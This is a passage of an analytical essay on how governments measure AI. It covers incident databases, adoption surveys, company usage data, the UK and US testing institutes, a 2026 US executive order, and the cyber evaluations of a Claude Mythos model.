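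Even with cleaner entries, incident databases built from press reports could not give a rate of harm, because press reports supply neither the number of harms nor the amount of AI use. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reported that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 count had passed the 2024 total by October. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, attributed part of the rise to closer media attention and called all reporting "a fraction of the lived realities" of people harmed by AI.

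*Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) found that the database took in fewer reports in 2022 because of limits in data collection, not because there were fewer incidents. Unless the editors have since filled that gap, growth measured from 2022 looks steeper than it was. Comparisons between companies are also unreliable, because more than a third of the incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer.

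OECD figures show that AI incidents are getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts reports into 14 themes and compares each theme's share of coverage over time. This corrects for the overall growth in AI news, but it still measures what journalists write about.

The databases are better at revealing new kinds of harm. Booth reported that since 2023, incidents involving deepfake video have outnumbered those involving self-driving cars, face recognition and content moderation combined. A health ministry would treat such a signal as a reason to collect proper data.

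### Asking businesses

Official surveys avoid the problem of press attention because statisticians choose whom to ask. The US Census Bureau surveys part of a sample of about 1.2 million firms every two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7% said they had recently used AI to produce goods or services, and two years later just under 10% said so. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) asks about AI in some rounds of a voluntary survey of about 39,000 businesses. The share using AI rose from 9% in September 2023 to 23% in September 2025. Both countries' shares have very likely grown since.

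The gap between the two countries is little evidence of which is ahead, because the ONS asked about any use of several technologies, whereas the Census Bureau asked only about use in producing goods or services. When the bureau later broadened its question to any business function, its figure rose sharply. Both surveys' headline shares also count every firm equally, so a corner shop counts as much as a bank, and a firm where one employee uses a chatbot counts as much as one that has rebuilt its work around agents. The surveys are good for comparing sectors and following a trend, but they can't show which tasks AI has taken over.

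### Who holds the usage data

AI companies can see those tasks. For its Economic Index, Anthropic uses software to match people's conversations with its chatbot, Claude, to the tasks in O\*NET, and publishes the totals. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) drew on hundreds of millions of anonymized interactions with the AI company Perplexity's web browser. Several of its authors worked for Perplexity, and one was at Harvard.

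Each company sees only how its own customers use AI. Stein compared the share of activity classed as computing and mathematical work in different studies. It was 6.5% for Microsoft's Bing Copilot, about 36% for both ChatGPT and Claude's chatbot, 52% for developers connecting to Claude directly, and 92% for downloads of agent tools. The studies used different methods and periods, which explains some of the spread. Even so, a minister who relied on one company's data to understand how AI is used at work could be badly misled.

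Company data are one of several private sources. METR, a non-profit, measures how long a task AI agents can complete on their own. It differs from the other main bodies in who pays and what it can see:

| Body | Who pays | Where the data come from | Main limit on independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Index | Stanford University and sponsors, including technology companies | Published research and data from partners such as LinkedIn | Needs partners for data on jobs |
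| Epoch AI | Grants, donations and commissions | Public documents, with estimates to fill gaps | Some clients build the models it studies |
| METR | Donations | Its own tests of models | Needs developers' permission for deeper access |
| Economic Index | Anthropic | Conversations with Claude | A company studies its own product |

Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments did not act, private interests would fill the gap with measures that served themselves. The first part of that prediction, that private interests would fill the gap, fits the tracking of AI use fairly well. The most detailed evidence on which tasks people give to AI comes from companies, which decide what to release. Even AISI's study depended on Anthropic. Stein counted tools built to Anthropic's standard, sorted them with Anthropic's model, and adapted the sorting method from an Anthropic paper. Clark, who had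 also helped run the AI Index, co-wrote that paper.

The second half of the prediction has weaker support. Philanthropy pays for much of the work at Epoch AI and METR, and Whittlestone and Clark did not foresee how large a part such non-profits would play. Anthropic publishes its index free, and nothing in it obviously serves only to sell Claude. The best evidence for the prediction is FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that OpenAI paid Epoch AI to create and on which the public would judge OpenAI's models. OpenAI got access to most of the problems and solutions, and Epoch AI disclosed the funding only weeks after releasing the test. The prediction was also conditional on governments failing to act, and they did act in part.

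The case for company research is that only the companies have the data. Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, pointed out that governments had no power to demand it. Another argument is privacy. They warned that political freedom would suffer if officials could scan people's conversations with chatbots, and a company that publishes only totals avoids that risk.

However, a company can drop an inconvenient statistic or stop publishing, and outsiders cannot check the totals against the conversations. Stein also expects that providers do not monitor the highest-stakes uses. Stein and Dunlop described a way to avoid many of these problems. Card companies send the ONS anonymized payment data, which the ONS publishes for economic research. AI companies could do the same with usage data, so that a public body would choose the statistics without receiving anyone's conversations.

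### The gaps of 2023

The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested that the UK government start three small projects at once. One was a national public record of AI harms that would include cases reported to regulators but not to the press. The UK does not appear to have such a record, and the international databases still depend on news reports. Another was regular government data on computing power, drawn partly from import duties and export controls. Epoch AI remains the main public source of such data, and it has to estimate what companies keep secret.

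The last was advance notice of large training runs. AISI's early access to models only partly provides this, because it begins after most of the training is done. AISI has come closer to another of the report's ideas, a central body that deals directly with developers of general-purpose models so that each regulator doesn't have to.

The report also left open how to measure, rather than predict, AI's effect on jobs, and described the ONS as best placed to do so. The ONS now tracks AI adoption. In February 2026 AISI and the government's new Future of Work Unit published a pilot study of how much AI speeds up common workplace tasks. Neither the adoption data nor the pilot study can establish whether an employer who adopts AI later hires fewer people. To find out, somebody would have to link firms' use of AI to their payroll records over several years.

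## How test results reach government decisions

Whittlestone and Clark feared that a government might set up a measurement body without connecting it to decision-makers. Both institutes have since moved closer to their heads of government, the UK institute through a reorganization of ministries and the US centre through a series of improvised arrangements. The two differ greatly in funding and stability.

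### Budgets and leaders

In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute listed £66 million in yearly funding, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to publicly funded supercomputers. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser, a role in which she reported directly to the prime minister and the science secretary, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser*. This gave test results a very short route to decision-makers, though it depended on one person holding both jobs.

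The institute was part of the science department, DSIT, until July 2026, when a new prime minister broke up the department. The institute then moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a new AI taskforce at the centre of government, with its own prime ministerial adviser, runs overall AI strategy. Henry de Zoete became the institute's director in August. He had advised an earlier prime minister on AI and led the founding of the institute, according to the UK government's *Henry De Zoete*. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that the interim director, Adam Beaumont, was returning to GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency.

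The US centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. It also lost two directors in 2026. Collin Burns held the job for four days in April. The Democratic congressman Khanna wrote in *Khanna letter to Commerce on CAISI* (2026) that many people blamed the administration's hostility to Burns's former employer. Chris Fall took over the same month and resigned in July. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then took on the job as well, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026). The centre still had no permanent head in November.

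Members of Congress have tried to increase CAISI's funding. A draft bill would have authorized $100 million, but most Democrats objected to its clause overriding state AI laws. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a procedural rule then blocked an attempt in late June to add funding to another bill.

In October 2026 the White House planned to bring in three senior officials from the centre, by then called CAISSI, to report to its science policy director and its national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing a report by The Information, gave coordination problems with the Commerce Department as the official reason. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

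Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others reply that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This reply has some merit, since Whittlestone and Clark were concerned about distance from decision-makers. The UK institute is also close to its prime minister and still publishes, so closeness alone need not stop a testing body from publishing. But an informal reporting line gives the centre little protection if the White House dislikes a result.

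Whittlestone and Clark worried that companies would influence the monitoring to serve their own interests, but they did not discuss the danger that a government might prefer to keep the results quiet.

### Who sees the results

AISI gives its results to developers, briefs officials in the UK and allied governments, and publishes some of them. The US centre now publishes less. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarizing a Wall Street Journal story, described the June 2026 instruction for the centre to stop publishing as a pause while the administration carried out a new executive order, but the centre later published studies of two Chinese models. In August Khanna complained that the centre no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for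 AI Standards and Innovation* (2026)). By November the Associated Press was reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

Some Republicans objected too. In his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre's published work on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models. He was content for the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, to work alongside the centre.

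A president can still use secret test results, but outsiders can't check whether the tests were sound, and the public rankings proposed in 2021 would be impossible.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order behind the pause on 2 June 2026. The text, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary process:

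1. Security agencies and the Treasury develop classified benchmarks of AI models' cyber abilities.
2. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", and which models qualify.
3. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

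The 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, so officials may see it well before the public does. NIST, the US centre's parent agency, has only a consulting role. The order also states that the process does not authorize a compulsory licence for AI models.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials finished the framework by its August deadline. It is still hard to examine how the framework works. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that a nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued for records and reached an agreement with the administration in September, but the administration then declined to produce key documents.

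The main technical criticism is that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argued that this leaves no outside expert to catch mistakes. Liu proposed adding assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and take no money from the developers they would assess. The agencies would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time, which matters in a 30-day window, but the assessors could review the benchmarks and the threshold before any particular model arrives.

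The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists other weak points. Developers may decline to take part, the NSA may define covered models too narrowly, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks. The benchmarks cover only cyber abilities, so being unusually good at helping people make pathogens would not make a model covered.

### Claude Mythos Preview

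Claude Mythos Preview is a good case for tracing the path from a test result to a government decision, because the test, the order and much of the politics between them are on record. Anthropic considered the model so dangerous that it started a programme of more than $100 million to secure critical software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

The AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos Preview two kinds of test, described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI concluded that the model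 could attack small, weakly defended systems. It left open whether the model could break into well-defended ones, because the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

The main events ran as follows:

- 7 April 2026: Anthropic announces Mythos Preview. AISI's results are public by the middle of the month.
- 21 May: Trump is due to sign an executive order on advanced AI but calls it off hours beforehand, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's briefing.
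- 2 June: Trump signs a reduced version.
- 9 June: Anthropic releases two successors, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5.
- 12 June: the Commerce Department orders Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both new models. Anthropic shuts them off for every customer.

Duncan and Zakrzewski (2026) reported that the president dropped the May version after last-minute lobbying by technology executives and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. That version would have asked companies for up to 90 days of access, according to *Trump Signs AI Model Executive Order*, a notice from the National Association of Manufacturers.

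The signed order doesn't name a model or cite a test. The White House connected the order with Mythos, saying it would help address software flaws identified by models like Anthropic's. Mythos therefore probably influenced the order, but this doesn't show that AISI's evaluation did. US officials could have relied on Anthropic's own account or on work by their own agencies. The clearest documented use of the evaluation is AISI's advice to British organizations to install security updates, control access and keep thorough logs.

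#### Early warning

In 2021 Whittlestone and Clark wrote that if governments noticed a spike in research on AI for cyberattacks, they might put more money into cyberdefence. AISI has since found a similar trend in AI's cyber abilities, cutting its estimate of their doubling time from eight months to 4.7 by February 2026, as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then went well beyond even the faster trend. The monitoring gave months of warning that attacks were getting easier, but it did not predict how large the next jump would be.

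Much of the June order is about defence. It provides for a clearinghouse to coordinate the repair of software flaws, more hiring of security specialists, and a search for existing grants that could pay for finding flaws. Whittlestone and Clark had hoped for this sort of response. But it was prompted by the release of a startling model rather than by the earlier trend, and it depended on money Congress had already approved.

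#### Surprise and haste

Whittlestone and Clark also predicted that unpleasant surprises would lead to hurried, ill-informed lawmaking. The June order came eight weeks after Anthropic's announcement, following a late rewrite. It gave the agencies 60 days to define its central term, "covered frontier model".

The Commerce Department's action of 12 June looks even more hurried. It imposed a licensing requirement on Anthropic's new models under a 2018 export control law, only ten days after an order that disclaimed any such requirement. *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), from Representative Liccardo's office, calls this a significant new application of export control powers. The department feared that Chinese and Russian intelligence services could use the models, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models*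 (2026). Anthropic said the ban applied to foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

It is hard to explain this decision from public test results. Epoch AI noted that Mythos 5 scored only modestly higher than Mythos Preview on cyber benchmarks, and that sceptics had said GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of them. Yet the Commerce Department's action applied only to Anthropic. Officials may have had classified evidence of a larger difference. They must have lifted or relaxed the ban within weeks, because AISI, a foreign government body, was testing Mythos 5 in late July. In August five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its policy on access to advanced models, complaining of uncertainty (Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump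 administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026)).

These events resemble the prediction, with executive action in place of legislation. But Whittlestone and Clark expected governments to be surprised and act hastily if they did not measure AI, and in this case both governments had testing bodies. One had published its results about seven weeks before the order. The US centre may have been too small to be a fair trial of the proposal, and the response might have been worse without any testing. Even so, the case counts against the idea that good measurements lead to orderly decisions. The disputes in May were about how much to ask of companies, which no cyber benchmark could have settled.

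### Brussels and the international network

The European Union combines testing with enforcement. The European Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models under the AI Act, which presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The AI Office can demand documents and test the model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. The Commission can order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

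The notification rule addresses the 2021 plan's reliance on published figures for computing power. The AI Office is also protected against the feared failure, because the people who receive the findings can act on them. But companies may be less candid with it. AISI says its voluntary collaborations give it a privileged view of how companies develop their models, and a company has less reason to volunteer awkward facts to an office that can fine it. The act gave the Commission these enforcement powers only from 2 August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how much this matters.

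The international network has no powers over companies. Nine countries and the EU launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members run the same tests on the same model and compare results, which shows how much a score depends on how a laboratory sets up the test. They began with Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, so they needed no special access. Later rounds covered AI agents and more languages.

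In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "Safety" as the UK and US institutes had already done. The new name is close to Whittlestone and Clark's vocabulary, though that is weak evidence of influence. Of all these bodies, the network is the closest to what they feared, because no government has to act on its findings. This matters less than it would for a national institute, because the network's job is to make tests comparable.

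### Should access be compulsory?

In 2024, Clark favored measuring AI but being slow to give regulators powers that they would be unlikely to hand back. Others argue against this that voluntary access fails when it matters most, and they can point to AISI's loss of early access in September 2026. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) pointed out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that giving the institute a legal right to see models would take legislation.

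British ministers have so far resisted giving the AI Security Institute binding regulatory functions. When a member of the House of Lords asked about this in October 2025, Baroness Lloyd answered for the government that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. In a debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, an MP called voluntary commitments insufficient and got much the same answer, along with a reference to new powers over chatbots. Regulating at the point of use works for a biased recruitment tool, which does its harm where it is used, but less well for a model that can break into computer networks, because attackers may have the model by the time a regulator sees it in use. The government has since moved slightly. According to Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, it declined in September 2026 to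 support a bill to ban superintelligent AI but was exploring narrower measures on national security.

American experience supports Clark in one respect. The Commerce Department used a 2018 export law to force a company to withdraw its best models from foreigners, with little public explanation. People who distrust an administration's competence have reason to hesitate before giving it more power. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), for instance, argues that cuts to agencies and susceptibility to outside interests undermine trust in the current administration.

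But governments do sometimes give powers back. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. An executive order is much easier to undo than a statute, so Clark's warning may still hold for legislation.

A duty to report also gives government less power than a licensing requirement. Officials could learn about a model but not forbid it, and Clark's objection applies mainly to the power to forbid. A reporting law therefore looks like the best answer to the failures of voluntary access, provided that legislators keep it narrow. The EU instead put both kinds of power in one act. A British reporting law alone would not have settled the dispute of September 2026, because OpenAI and Anthropic would have had a legal duty to the UK and a contrary request from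 their own government.
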